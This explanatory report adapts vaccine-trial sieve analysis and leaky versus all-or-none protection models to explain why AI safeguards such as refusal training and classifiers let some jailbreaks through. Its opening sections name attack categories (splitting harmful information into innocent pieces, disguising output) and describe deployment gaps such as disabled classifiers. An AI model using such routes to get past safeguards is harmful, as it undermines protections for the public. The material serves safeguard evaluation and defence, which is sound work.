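# Uneven coverage or incomplete uptake: using vaccine-trial sieve analysis to explain why an AI safeguard still fails

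## Three reasons why a partly effective safeguard lets attacks through

An AI safeguard is a measure that a developer adds to an AI model to keep it from giving harmful help. Two common kinds are refusal training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, and classifiers, which are separate models that screen the user's messages and the main model's replies and block the exchange if they detect forbidden content. Neither works every time. People get round both with jailbreaks, which *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines as prompts crafted to bypass safeguards and draw out content that the system would normally refuse to provide.

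When a safeguard stops only some attacks, its developer needs to know why the others got through, because the right fix depends on the reason. Vaccine statisticians face the same problem when vaccinated people become infected. One of their tools is sieve analysis, which compares the types of infection that occur with and without the vaccine. There seems to be no published sieve analysis of an AI safeguard, so this report adapts the method from vaccine trials, starting with invented numbers for simplicity.

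### Four safeguards with 400 failures each

Suppose 1,000 attackers each make one attempt to get a particular piece of harmful help from a model. Their goals fall into four categories of 250. All 1,000 succeed without a safeguard, and 400 succeed with one. Those 400 are residual failures, meaning attacks that succeed although the developer assigned a safeguard to stop them. At least four quite different safeguards would produce that number.

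Safeguard A stops every attack in three of the four categories and none in the fourth, but it is in force for only 80% of attackers. The other 20% reach the model by a route where nobody switched it on. Safeguard B stops every attack in all four categories, but is in force for only 60% of attackers. Safeguard C is always in force and blocks each attempt in any category with probability 0.6. Safeguard D is also always in force, but it blocks each attempt with probability 0.8 in three categories and does nothing in the fourth.

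| Safeguard (invented) | Categories covered | In force for | Chance of blocking a covered attempt | Residual failures by category | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 4 | 80% | 1 | 50, 50, 50, 250 | 400 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 60% | 1 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 400 |
| C | 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.6 | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 400 |
| D | 3 of 4 | 100% | 0.8 | 50, 50, 50, 250 | 400 |

The counts are averages, and the counts in a real run would vary around them. Under A, a fifth of the 250 attackers in each covered category meet no safeguard, which gives 50 failures per category, and all 250 attackers in the fourth category succeed. Under D, all 250 attackers meet the safeguard, and the 50 failures come from the fifth who get past it.

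A partly effective safeguard can let an attack through for three reasons. The attack may fall outside the safeguard's coverage, which is the set of attack categories it can stop. Uptake may be incomplete, so that the safeguard is not in force for that attacker. The attack may also be a leak, meaning that it succeeds by chance even though the safeguard is in force and covers its category.

Sorting the failures by category reveals the coverage gaps in A and D, which each have 250 failures in one category and 50 in each of the others. B and C have the same number of failures in every category. But A and D have identical rows, as do B and C, so after one attempt per attacker, no statistical test on these counts could distinguish incomplete uptake from a leak, however large the sample.

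The difference matters because B and C need different repairs. B needs fuller deployment, and its 400 failures would fall to zero if the safeguard covered everyone. C needs a stronger filter. If B's developer mistook its problem for C's and spent six months retraining the classifier, all 400 failures would remain, since the classifier already stops every attack that reaches it. If C's developer made the opposite mistake, they would look for unguarded routes into the model and find none.

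A and D each need two repairs. Both need the safeguard extended to the fourth category, which would halve their failures to 200. Preventing the rest would require fuller deployment for A and a stronger filter for D. The order matters somewhat for A, because widening coverage first would prevent 200 failures, while completing deployment first would prevent 150 and leave 250. These reductions add up to 350 rather than 400 because 50 attackers have a goal in the uncovered category and also meet no safeguard, so stopping them takes both repairs.

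### The same faults in deployed systems

Coverage gaps often result from a safeguard's design. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers that the AI company Anthropic trained on synthetic examples generated from a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The prototype targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so only the model's other protections could stop harmful requests on other subjects.

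The resulting unevenness is large. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for requests in a narrow category of biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The speaker attributes the gap to companies' investment in a subset of misuse. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes a similar pattern. AISI's testers found jailbreaks that work across a range of harmful requests in every system they tried, but the expert time needed to find one has risen for certain models and categories. For biological misuse, it rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart. These are differences of degree, so the invented example, which treats a category as either covered or not,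 is a simplification.

Attacks also differ by method. Maple and colleagues distinguish hazard categories, which describe the harmful outcome, from attack categories, which describe the mechanism someone uses to try to bring it about. Any mechanism can be used for any hazard, and a safeguard can have gaps in its coverage of either. Further testing of Anthropic's first classifiers showed that they covered the subject matter but missed some attack methods. Anthropic reports that they remained vulnerable to two broad categories of attack, one that splits harmful information into innocent-looking pieces and one that disguises the model's output.

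Failures of uptake attract less attention, perhaps because they look like routine infrastructure faults. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and converse with its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A flag intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic's later review found no clearly concerning misuse. No improvement to the classifiers could have protected that traffic, and a test of the classifiers on the ordinary product would have missed the problem.

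A smaller case shows how easily a deployment fault can be mistaken for a weakness in the filter. During the trial of Anthropic's prototype, one participant's report looked at first like a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all queries in a domain. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an implementation error. The output classifier had correctly flagged the content, but the system went on to deliver up to 128 more tokens (word fragments).

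Leaks arise because language models usually generate text by random sampling, so a model can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent 100 harmful prompts to two versions of Llama 2, an older Meta model with refusal training. When they raised the temperature, which makes sampling more random, more of the prompts went from almost no chance of success on a single try to a small chance. A small chance is serious if the attacker can try again. Repeating a prompt can also distinguish a leak from incomplete uptake.

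### How trials measure partial protection

The standard way to measure a vaccine's protection is the randomised trial. Investigators assign volunteers by chance to the vaccine or to a placebo, keep them from knowing which they received, and count the infections or illnesses in each group. The placebo group is the control arm, and its purpose is to show what would have happened to the vaccinated group without the vaccine. Efficacy, as Halloran (2024), in *Designs for Vaccine Studies*, defines it, is one minus the relative risk:

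efficacy = 1 − (risk with the vaccine ÷ risk without it)

For example, Polack, Thomas and colleagues report in *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* that 43,548 people were randomly assigned in equal proportions to receive the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, BNT162b2, or a placebo. From a week after the second dose, there were 8 cases of Covid-19 in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. Halloran divides each count by the group's person-years of follow-up, 2,214 for vaccine and 2,222 for placebo, and calculates an efficacy of 1 − (8/2,214)/(162/2,222), or 95.0%.

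Infections in vaccinated people, called breakthrough infections, are the vaccine trial's residual failures. The 8 people in the vaccine group who fell ill might have met a variant that the vaccine protects against poorly. Their immune systems might never have responded to the injection. Or the vaccine might have given them a high but imperfect chance of avoiding infection at each encounter with the virus, and they were unlucky. All three explanations fit an efficacy of 95%, just as all four invented safeguards fit 1 − 400/1,000, or 60%.

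Evaluations of AI safeguards usually report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of attack goals that a human or automated judge counts as achieved within a stated number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the rate is a share of goals, although its name suggests a share of attacks, and that researchers can raise it just by allowing more attempts at each goal. They re-examined one published comparison in which a new jailbreaking method scored 0.89 and its rival 0.31. The new method's score was based on the best of 392 responses to each prompt, and the rival's on a single response. They liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

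An attack success rate can be turned into something like a vaccine efficacy if the test has a control arm. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a test. The company generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and ran them on a version of Claude with the classifiers and a version without. The attack success rate was 86% without the classifiers and 4.4% with them, so the efficacy is 1 − 4.4/86, or about 95%. This is easy to confuse with the guarded model's refusal rate, which was also a little over 95%. The two figures are close only because the unguarded model refused so few of the prompts (14%). If it had refused half of them, an attack success rate of 4.4% with the classifiers would have meant an efficacy of about 91%, while the guarded model's refusal rate would have been the same.

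Maple and colleagues gave eight models 264 harmful prompts, first in their original form and then rewritten as jailbreaks. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. This comparison lacks a control arm without safeguards, since each model kept whatever safeguards it had in both conditions. The difference therefore measures the effect of jailbreaking, not how much harm the safeguards prevent. Under attack, the unsafe rate ranged from 14.78% for child sexual exploitation to 22.66% for intellectual property. Judging the safeguards' coverage from these figures would require knowing how the same models respond in each category with the safeguards removed.

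Suppose the attackers in the invented example had been unevenly spread, with 125 in each of three categories and 625 in the fourth. Safeguard B, which stops everything in all four categories for 60% of attackers, would then leave 50, 50, 50 and 250 failures. These are the same counts as in A's row of the table, even though B has no gap in coverage. Sorting the control arm into the same categories is the only way to tell that the fourth category had more failures because more people were trying it.

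### Edlefsen's question

In *Evaluating the dependence of a non-leaky intervention's partial efficacy*, Edlefsen (2012) uses trial data to ask how much of an intervention's partial efficacy comes from uneven efficacy across the types of failure, and how much from incomplete "take". "Take" is the vaccine researchers' word for uptake, and it is incomplete when some recipients never develop the relevant immune response. Edlefsen was working on HIV vaccines, where success has been scarce and researchers need to learn as much as possible from a disappointing trial to guide the next candidate. One regimen, tested in Thailand in the RV144 trial, had an estimated efficacy of 31%, which leaves most of the infections to explain. For safeguard A, the question is how far the missing fourth category accounts for the 400 failures, and how far the unguarded 20% of attackers do.

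His method gives the proportion of failures due to incomplete uptake. For A this is one half, which matches the 200 failures that wider coverage would prevent. But the method assumes that the intervention does not leak. Safeguard D has the same counts as A, so the method would also attribute half of D's failures to incomplete uptake, even though D is in force for all 1,000 attackers.

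## Leaky and all-or-none protection

If attackers tried a second time, those whom Safeguard A had stopped would fail again, because A does not leak, while those whom Safeguard D had stopped would have another one-in-five chance of getting through. Vaccine researchers have distinguished these two kinds of protection since the 1980s.

An all-or-none vaccine (often called "all-or-nothing") protects some recipients completely, however often they are exposed to the pathogen, and does nothing for the others. A leaky vaccine reduces the chance of infection at each exposure by the same proportion in every recipient, without eliminating it. Smith, Rodrigues and Fine described the two types in 1984 as models 1 and 2 in a paper on estimating efficacy from case-control and cohort studies. Struchiner and colleagues used the distinction in simulations of malaria vaccines in 1990, and Halloran and colleagues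 established the current names in papers published in 1991 and 1992.

### Infection after k exposures

Count as an exposure only an encounter that would infect an unprotected person, and suppose that each vaccinated person has k of them. If an all-or-none vaccine takes in a share p_t of recipients, those people escape every exposure and all the others succumb to the first. For any k of one or more,

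share infected = 1 − p_t

Now suppose the vaccine is leaky and blocks each exposure with probability e, independently of the others. A recipient stays uninfected only if the vaccine blocks all k exposures, which has probability e × e × … × e, or e^k. So

share infected = 1 − e^k

At k = 1 this is 1 − e, and the two models agree if e equals p_t. From the second exposure on, e^k is smaller than e, so the leaky vaccine protects fewer people. *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate* (Edlefsen, 2014) gives the example of a vaccine that blocks half of exposures. It protects about half of the people with one exposure, but only 0.5^9, or about 0.2%, of those with nine. An all-or-none vaccine that fully protects half its recipients would still protect half of the people with nine exposures.

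A single infection rate can't show whether a vaccine is leaky or all-or-none, even if the investigator knows the number of exposures, k. A leaky vaccine that blocks 92.6% of exposures leaves about half its recipients uninfected after nine, and so does an all-or-none vaccine that fully protects half of them. Investigators need infection rates at two or more levels of exposure to see whether protection stays constant or declines as exposures accumulate.

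Many real encounters would not infect even an unvaccinated person. Edlefsen therefore assumes that an encounter infects an unvaccinated person with some probability, and that a leaky vaccine multiplies that probability by a constant. Where infection is rare, hardly anyone has two encounters that would each have infected them without the vaccine, so the leaky and all-or-none models give nearly the same results. In one of his examples, 4% of low-risk people in the placebo group become infected during the trial. A leaky vaccine that blocks half of exposures would cut this to 2%, as would an all-or-none vaccine that fully protected half of them.

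The choice of efficacy measure starts to matter in longer trials in places with more infection. *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* (White, Griffin and colleagues, 2010) compares two measures. Risk-based efficacy compares the share of each group infected by the end of the trial. Rate-based efficacy compares each group's infections per year spent at risk. Under a leaky vaccine with equal exposure for everyone, the risk-based figure falls towards zero as the trial goes on, because everyone eventually catches malaria, while the rate-based figure stays at the true per-exposure value. Under an all-or-none vaccine, the rate-based figure rises, because the fully protected people stay in the at-risk group and keep adding years without infections. The risk-based figure stays constant, a result already present in *Measures of the Effects of Vaccination in a Randomly Mixing Population*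 (1991). An analyst who picks the wrong measure can therefore conclude that efficacy is falling or rising when nothing about the vaccine has changed.

### Protection that varies from person to person

There is no biological reason for a vaccine to sit at either extreme. White and colleagues place both models in a single family by describing the vaccine with an efficacy distribution, g(x). Here x is the probability that the vaccine blocks an exposure in a particular recipient, and g(x) gives the share of recipients who have that value. The average protection is

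average efficacy = ∫ x g(x) dx

This is the idea that Halloran, Haber and Longini had put forward in *Interpretation and estimation of vaccine efficacy under heterogeneity* (1992), where the summary efficacy weights the efficacy in each group of recipients by the group's size. A recipient with value x escapes k exposures with probability x^k, so for the whole vaccinated population

share infected = 1 − ∫ x^k g(x) dx

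A leaky vaccine gives every recipient the same x, while an all-or-none vaccine gives a share p_t of recipients x = 1 and the rest x = 0. A leaky-or-nothing vaccine falls between the two, giving partial protection to some people and none to others. A beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, can describe protection that varies continuously. Depending on its two parameters, it can be a narrow hump, flat, or U-shaped with most people near 0 or 1.

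The table shows outcomes for 1,000 vaccinated people under four hypothetical vaccines, each with an average efficacy of 50%. The leaky-or-nothing vaccine blocks 80% of exposures in 625 people and none in the other 375. The beta distribution used here is uniform, so every level of protection is equally common.

| Vaccine (invented) | Infected after 1 exposure | After 2 | After 5 | After 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
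| Leaky | 500 | 750 | 969 | 998 |
| Leaky-or-nothing | 500 | 600 | 795 | 916 |
| Flat beta distribution | 500 | 667 | 833 | 900 |
| All-or-none | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

The first column is the same throughout because the result of one exposure depends only on the average of x. The share of people who escape two exposures is the square of that average plus the variance of x. The variance is zero for the leaky vaccine, so a quarter of people escape both. It is 0.25 for the all-or-none vaccine, the largest possible with this average, so half escape both.

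White and colleagues prove that, for a given average efficacy, leaky protection protects the fewest people and all-or-none protection the most. The difference comes from repeated exposure. Someone with a 50% chance of escaping infection at each exposure is almost certain to be infected eventually, so two such people will almost certainly both be infected, whereas if one person has complete protection and the other has none, only the unprotected person will be.

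*Estimation and interpretation of heterogeneous vaccine efficacy against recurrent infections* (Mehtälä, Dagan and Auranen, 2016) considers a vaccine that protects some people completely and gives the rest leaky protection of varying strength. If a fraction *a* of recipients has complete protection and the rest all have the same partial protection *e*, the share infected after *k* exposures is (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*^*k*). As with a leaky vaccine, this share rises with more exposures, but it never exceeds 1 − *a*.

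Researchers can't read g(x) off a blood test; they have to vary the exposure to learn how protection varies. Lee, Nande and colleagues (2025) point out in *Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* that antibody levels can vary smoothly across a population even when protection is all-or-none. This happens if people above some antibody level are safe and people below it are not.

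### Experiments that vary the dose

*A Missing Dimension in Measures of Vaccination Impacts* (Gomes, Lipsitch and colleagues, 2014) explains how to distinguish leaky from all-or-none protection in animals. Researchers give groups of vaccinated and unvaccinated animals different doses of the pathogen and plot the share infected against the dose. If each of d particles has the same small chance p of starting an infection, the share of identical unvaccinated animals that become infected is 1 − exp(−pd), which rises steeply. A leaky vaccine that multiplies each particle's chance by 1 − e shifts this curve towards higher doses without changing its shape, so a large enough dose still infects every animal. Under an all-or-none vaccine that fully protects a share p_t of animals, the curve levels off at 1 − p_t. If the distribution of protection across animals lies between these two extremes, the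 curve rises more gradually.

Several of the same researchers then ran the experiment on rainbow trout (Langwig, Wargo and colleagues, 2017, *Vaccine Effects on Heterogeneity in Susceptibility and Implications for Population Health Management*). They used infectious hematopoietic necrosis virus, which kills farmed and wild fish of the salmon family. The team vaccinated some young trout and gave others a sham injection. About a month later they put groups of 20 fish of each kind into water with one of seven virus concentrations, from none up to 1,000 infectious units per microlitre. After an hour they moved the fish to clean water, and three days later they tested them for the virus.

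Infection rose steeply with concentration among unvaccinated fish, as expected if they were nearly alike, and more slowly among vaccinated fish. A model in which protection varied among vaccinated fish fitted far better than one in which all had equal protection. The difference was 59 points on the Bayesian information criterion, where a difference of ten counts as very strong evidence. The best-fitting beta distribution was U-shaped, with almost total protection for most vaccinated fish and almost none for a minority.

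The team's other experiment exposed vaccinated fish to two strains of the virus at once, as a stand-in for two successive exposures, which would not have worked because the first triggers a general immune response that makes a fish temporarily resistant. The researchers aimed for a dose at which each strain alone would infect about half the vaccinated fish. Leaky protection acts separately on each strain, so they expected it to leave 25% of fish with no infection, 50% with one strain and 25% with both. An all-or-none vaccine should leave 50% with no infection and 50% with both strains. Of 75 vaccinated fish, 48.0% had neither strain, 25.3% had one and 26.7% had both.

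The 26.7% of vaccinated fish that caught both strains falls between the two predictions, but this comparison makes the leaky model look better than it should. Each strain infected only about 39% of the vaccinated fish, so independent infections would have given both strains to only about 15% of them. The single infections are also weaker evidence against all-or-none protection than they seem. All-or-none protection rules out single infections only if every unprotected fish catches both strains, yet 41% of the unvaccinated fish caught just one. The result therefore supports a vaccine that is close to all-or-none, which is how Langwig and colleagues interpret it.

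Groups of 20 are small for this purpose. Gomes and colleagues simulated such experiments with 50 animals per dose and could recognise a U-shaped distribution with 95% accuracy in only 57% of the cases they tried, though they had chosen cases near the flat distribution, where the decision is hardest. They also knew of no unequivocal evidence for a purely all-or-none vaccine, and proposed calling vaccines that come close "polarised".

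HIV researchers often vary the number of exposures instead, giving animals repeated low doses of virus until they become infected. *Preclinical Assessment of HIV Vaccines and Microbicides by Repeated Low-Dose Virus Challenges* analyses this design assuming that the vaccine is leaky, but acknowledges that the vaccine may affect individual animals differently. The design also depends on failed exposures not changing an animal's susceptibility. If each failed exposure acted as a small extra dose of vaccine, infections would become less frequent as exposures continued, and a leaky vaccine could look like an all-or-none one. Regoes examined past studies for this effect in *The Role of Exposure History on HIV Acquisition* (2012) and found no evidence of it in most of them, although he could not exclude a small effect.

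Researchers can seldom do any of this to people, so they look for natural differences in exposure. Lee and colleagues describe a study of Covid-19 in vaccinated prisoners that measured exposure by whether they shared a cell, a cell block, or neither with an infected person. Protection appeared weaker with closer exposure, as it would with a leaky vaccine. For whooping cough, by contrast, models that combined some all-or-none failure with waning immunity matched decades of case records better than a leaky model did. The type of protection seems to differ from one vaccine to another.

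### What it does to an epidemic

In an epidemic, vaccinated people may meet the pathogen many times, so the difference between the two models can grow large. Lee and colleagues simulated epidemics under both models with the same average efficacy. R0, the number of people one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible, sets the speed of spread. With R0 at 2.5, their simulated epidemic infects 90% of an unvaccinated population. They also built three scenarios loosely based on phases of the Covid-19 pandemic.

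| Simulated epidemic | Share vaccinated | Vaccine efficacy | Infected if leaky | Infected if all-or-none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 of 2.5, vaccination beforehand | 50% | 60% | 63% | 50% |
| Fast campaign during a wave (Israel, 2020–21) | rising to 60% | 90% | 37% | 37% |
| Delta wave (United States, 2021) | 50% | 80% | 54% | 49% |
| Omicron wave (highly vaccinated countries, 2021–22) | 90% | 50% | 41% | 27% |

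The epidemics start out similar because both vaccines block the same share of first exposures. The epidemic under the leaky vaccine then becomes larger as people with leaky protection are repeatedly exposed to the virus. The difference is greatest when efficacy is near 50%, the virus spreads fast, and many people are vaccinated before the virus spreads widely. At most, the all-or-none vaccine reduced epidemic size by about 30 percentage points more than the leaky vaccine. The difference disappears if vaccination stops the outbreak early, as in the Israeli scenario, or if the vaccine only makes infected people less infectious.

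*Vaccination Programs for Endemic Infections* (Ragonnet, Trauer and colleagues, 2015) had found the same for diseases that circulate permanently. With its standard settings, an all-or-none vaccine was 70% effective across the population and a leaky one was 63% effective. Raising R0 to 5 lowered these figures to 44% and 23%.

Real vaccines can fall short of all-or-none protection and still provide most of its benefit. Langwig and colleagues put the distribution of protection from their two-strain experiment into a simulated outbreak with an R0 of 2. The outbreak infected 45% of the population, compared with 80% if everyone had the same average protection and 36% if protection was strictly all-or-none.

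The type of protection can also change who should get the vaccine when there isn't enough for everyone. Lee and colleagues find that if protection is all-or-none, it is best to vaccinate whichever of two groups contributes more to transmission. If protection is leaky, that group may be so heavily exposed that many of its vaccinated members catch the disease anyway, and the doses can do more good in the other group.

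*Leaky protection reveals three patterns in the relative advantages of vaccination strategies* (Xing, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares vaccinating the most exposed people with vaccinating the oldest, using a model of 2,279 residents built from a household survey. Half the residents received a leaky vaccine. At 80% efficacy and an R0 of 1, vaccinating the most exposed lowered the share of residents ever infected by 2.68 percentage points and the number infected at the peak by 21, compared with vaccinating the oldest. At an R0 of 3, it still lowered the peak, by about 71 people, but raised the share ever infected by 3.58 points. Vaccination was postponing infections in the most exposed people more than preventing them. At an R0 of 18.6, over 99% of residents were infected under either policy, and vaccinating the oldest gave a slightly lower peak. In an all-or-none version with high transmission,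 moving doses towards the most exposed lowered the peak, but the share ever infected showed no clear trend.

### A vaccine that fails only at high doses

A hypothetical vaccine might block every exposure to fewer than 100 virus particles, in every recipient, and no exposure to 100 or more. It would fit neither definition, because it would protect everyone completely on some occasions and not at all on others.

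How the vaccine behaves depends on the number of particles in each exposure. If every exposure involves 50 particles, nobody is infected, and the vaccine is all-or-none with p_t equal to 1. If every exposure involves 500, p_t is 0. But suppose each exposure has an independent 50% chance of exceeding the limit. A recipient then escapes infection after k exposures only if all of them are below the limit, which has probability 0.5^k, so the share infected is 1 − 0.5^k. This is the formula for a leaky vaccine with e equal to 0.5, although the protection itself involves no chance. If the limit also varies between recipients, any fixed dose will divide them into those who are safe and those who are not, and p_t will fall as the dose rises.

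"Leaky" and "all-or-none" therefore describe a vaccine together with the exposures that vaccinated people face. If large exposures are counted as a separate type that this vaccine does not cover, its protection could also be called some-or-none, meaning complete against one type of exposure and absent against another.

Such a vaccine would also complicate the usual interpretation of dose experiments. Langwig, Gomes and colleagues (2019) note in *Limited available evidence supports theoretical predictions of reduced vaccine efficacy* that only the total dose matters in the standard model, so ten exposures to 50 particles carry the same risk as one exposure to 500. With the hypothetical vaccine, the ten small exposures infect nobody and the single large one overcomes the protection. An experiment that gave animals the same total dose both ways could reveal the difference, provided that the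 early exposures did not immunise them. Varying the size of a single dose might not, because if the limit differed from animal to animal, infections would rise gradually with the dose, much as they do when protection is partial.

Few experiments come close to settling whether real vaccines behave this way. Langwig and colleagues searched 5,389 articles and found nine studies that tested protection against infection at more than one dose of the pathogen. Efficacy fell with dose in seven of them. The other two showed no consistent trend, and in one of these, no mice vaccinated against *Brucella abortus* became infected at doses spanning five orders of magnitude. Efficacy also falls with dose under ordinary leaky protection, so the seven declines are not evidence of a limit. In the team's simulations, a vaccine with 80% efficacy at the lowest doses had almost none at the highest when all recipients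 had similar protection, but kept more than 40% when protection was polarised.

A malaria vaccine tested in mice shows how hard the two explanations are to separate. In *Comparison of Plasmodium berghei challenge models*, researchers injected vaccinated mice with 300 parasites, and 70% of the mice escaped infection. The vaccine performed poorly in a repeat of the experiment, but the second batch of parasites was much more infectious. Infecting half the mice took 178 parasites from the first batch and fewer than 30 from the second. The 300 parasites injected were therefore less than twice that dose in the first experiment and more than ten times it in the second. A leaky vaccine would fail more often against the stronger challenge, and so would one with a fixed limit. To tell which it was, the researchers would have needed to give another group of vaccinated mice the stronger challenge in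 several small doses.

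## Sieve analysis: comparing breakthrough infections by type

Varying the exposure shows how a vaccine's protection differs between people. To learn how it differs between types of pathogen, investigators compare the types found in breakthrough infections with those found in the control arm's infections. Gilbert, Self and Ashby (1998), in *Statistical methods for assessing differential vaccine protection against human immunodeficiency virus types*, worked out how to do this for HIV, a virus so diverse that a vaccine may protect much better against some strains than others.

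A circulating strain has to get past the body's natural defences to infect anyone, and in vaccinated people it also has to get past the vaccine, which acts as a sieve. If the vaccine blocks every strain equally well, vaccinated people have fewer infections but the same mix of strains as unvaccinated people. If it blocks some strains better than others, the strains it blocks least well make up a larger share of infections in vaccinated people. Statisticians call this difference in protection between strains a sieve effect.

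The type, or "mark", can be a category, such as one of the four kinds of dengue virus, or a number, such as the genetic distance between the infecting virus and the strain used to make the vaccine. Gilbert, Self and Ashby offered a model for each kind of mark. *Sieve analysis* (Gilbert, Self and colleagues, 2001) then surveyed reports of vaccine trials, found little systematic work on the question, and applied the method to trials for cholera, HIV, hepatitis B, rotavirus and pneumococcus.

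### Relative protection from infected cases

Let RR(s) be the chance that one exposure to type s infects a vaccinated person, divided by the chance that it infects an unvaccinated person. The efficacy against type s is 1 − RR(s). With type 1 as the reference, the quantity that sieve analysis estimates is

odds ratio = RR(s) ÷ RR(1)

A value of 1 means the vaccine protects equally well against both types, and a value of 3 means the relative risk for type s is three times that for type 1.

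Suppose infection is rare, and people in both groups have on average c exposures to type s, each of which infects an unvaccinated person with probability q. With N_p people in the control arm and N_v in the vaccine group, the expected numbers of type s infections are roughly

control arm: N_p × c × q

vaccine group: N_v × c × q × RR(s)

Dividing the second by the first leaves (N_v ÷ N_p) × RR(s), which doesn't depend on how common the type is or how easily it infects. The group sizes remain, but they are the same for every type, so they cancel when the analyst divides the result for type s by the result for type 1.

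A dengue trial called CYD14 gives a real example. Shao (2017), in *Accounting for subject-level heterogeneity in sieve analysis of vaccine efficacy*, lists the cases of each dengue type among children in five Southeast Asian countries. Here are two of the four types:

| Dengue type | Cases, vaccine group | Cases, control arm | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DENV-4 | 39 | 70 | 0.56 |
| DENV-2 | 94 | 70 | 1.34 |

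The odds ratio is 1.34/0.56, or about 2.4. The two types were equally common among unvaccinated children, but DENV-2 caused 2.4 times as many cases as DENV-4 among vaccinated children, so the vaccine protected less well against DENV-2 than against DENV-4.

The vaccine's efficacy against either type can't be calculated from these 273 cases alone, because it also depends on the size of each group. If the groups had been the same size, these case counts would mean that the vaccine cut DENV-4 cases by 44% and raised DENV-2 cases by 34%. But the trial gave the vaccine to twice as many children as received the placebo (6,846 against 3,422 in Shao's table), so the efficacy was about 72% against DENV-4 and 33% against DENV-2. The odds ratio is 2.4 for both sets of group sizes.

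Health agencies often have data only on people who were infected. Brown, Mook and colleagues (2025), in *Case-only analysis of routine surveillance data*, applied the method to 80,143 Covid-19 cases from five European countries. Comparing cases from the same country and day, they estimated an odds ratio of 2.30 for the Delta variant relative to Alpha after full vaccination. If efficacy against Alpha was 90%, this implies 77% against Delta. If it was 60%, it implies 8%. Brown and colleagues also point out that a variant the vaccine works better against can still cause more infections among vaccinated people than another variant if it is circulating more widely.

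Knowing from outside evidence that the vaccine has no effect on the reference type can supply the missing level, because RR(1) is then 1 and the odds ratio equals RR(s). Brown and colleagues describe a 1980 study of a pneumococcal vaccine that used this approach and presumed that the vaccine did nothing against strains it did not contain.

### Equal exposure

Gilbert (2001), in *Interpretability and robustness of sieve analysis models for assessing HIV strain variations*, set out four assumptions that allow the estimates to be interpreted in terms of protection per exposure. He concluded that the only essential one is that vaccinated and unvaccinated participants have the same distribution of exposure. Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, and blinding stops people from behaving differently because they know what they received.

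Suppose blinding fails and vaccinated people take more risks. If their exposure to every type rises by the same proportion, the vaccine will look less effective than it is, but the odds ratio will still be right. If the extra risks change the mix of types they are exposed to, the odds ratio will be wrong too, and a vaccine that protects equally against every type will appear to have a sieve effect.

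Vaccination is not randomised in surveillance data, so Brown and colleagues had to assume that vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same country on the same day met the variants in the same proportions. Travellers could break this assumption because travel rules meant that many were vaccinated, and they were more likely to bring in a new variant. When the team left out imported cases and cases with unknown import status, the odds ratio for Omicron BA.1 relative to Delta moved towards 1, while the other comparisons barely changed.

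### Only the first infection counts

Gilbert's other three assumptions matter mainly because a trial usually records only each participant's first infection, so someone who catches one type can't later count as a case of another. Statisticians therefore call the types competing risks.

Competition does not bias the odds ratio if all four assumptions hold. Infections remove people from the control group faster than from the vaccine group, but within each group this loss reduces later infections of every type by the same proportion. If an assumption fails, the loss can reduce infections of one type more than another.

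One of the assumptions is that the relative prevalence of the types stays constant during the trial. Imagine that only type 1 circulates in the first year and only type 2 in the second, and that each infects 60% of the unvaccinated people who are still uninfected. The vaccine halves this risk for both types. With 1,000 people in each group, the invented results are:

| | Type 1 cases, year 1 | Uninfected at start of year 2 | Type 2 cases, year 2 |
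|---|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 600 | 400 | 240 |
| Vaccine group | 300 | 700 | 210 |

Based on the case counts, efficacy appears to be 50% against type 1 and 12.5% against type 2, with an odds ratio of 1.75, but the vaccine works equally well against both. By the second year, so many people in the control arm had already had type 1 that few were left to catch type 2. If each type infected 6% of people instead of 60%, the odds ratio would be 1.03. This fits Gilbert's conclusion that the models are highly robust to changes in prevalence, which he based partly on simulations of an HIV vaccine trial then under way in Bangkok.

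Gilbert also assumes that, within each group, everyone has the same biological susceptibility to a given strain. If people differ, the most susceptible members of the control group are infected early, and those who remain are less susceptible than the people still uninfected in the vaccine group. The vaccine then seems to lose efficacy as the trial goes on. If people who are susceptible to one type are not especially susceptible to another, the odds ratio can also change over time. Gilbert removes the need for this assumption by adding random effects to the model to account for unmeasured differences between people.

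### When the vaccine does not take in everyone

The remaining assumption is that the vaccine has a homogeneous effect, meaning it is leaky and reduces risk separately for each type. Incomplete uptake violates this assumption.

A hypothetical vaccine completely protects 75% of recipients against type 1 and, independently, 75% against type 2, which is three times as common. The trial has 1,000 people in each group and runs until 90% of the control group is infected, with 225 cases of type 1 and 675 of type 2. The vaccine group would have about 96 cases of type 1 and 196 of type 2. The apparent efficacy is therefore 57% against type 1 and 71% against type 2, when it should be 75% for both.

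The rarer type, type 1, seems to get through more easily because the vaccine leaves more people for it to infect. In the control arm, type 2 usually infects people first. In the vaccine group, many people are immune to type 2 but not to type 1, so they stay uninfected long enough for type 1 to infect them. If the trial stopped when 10% of the control arm was infected, the same calculation would give 74% and 75%.

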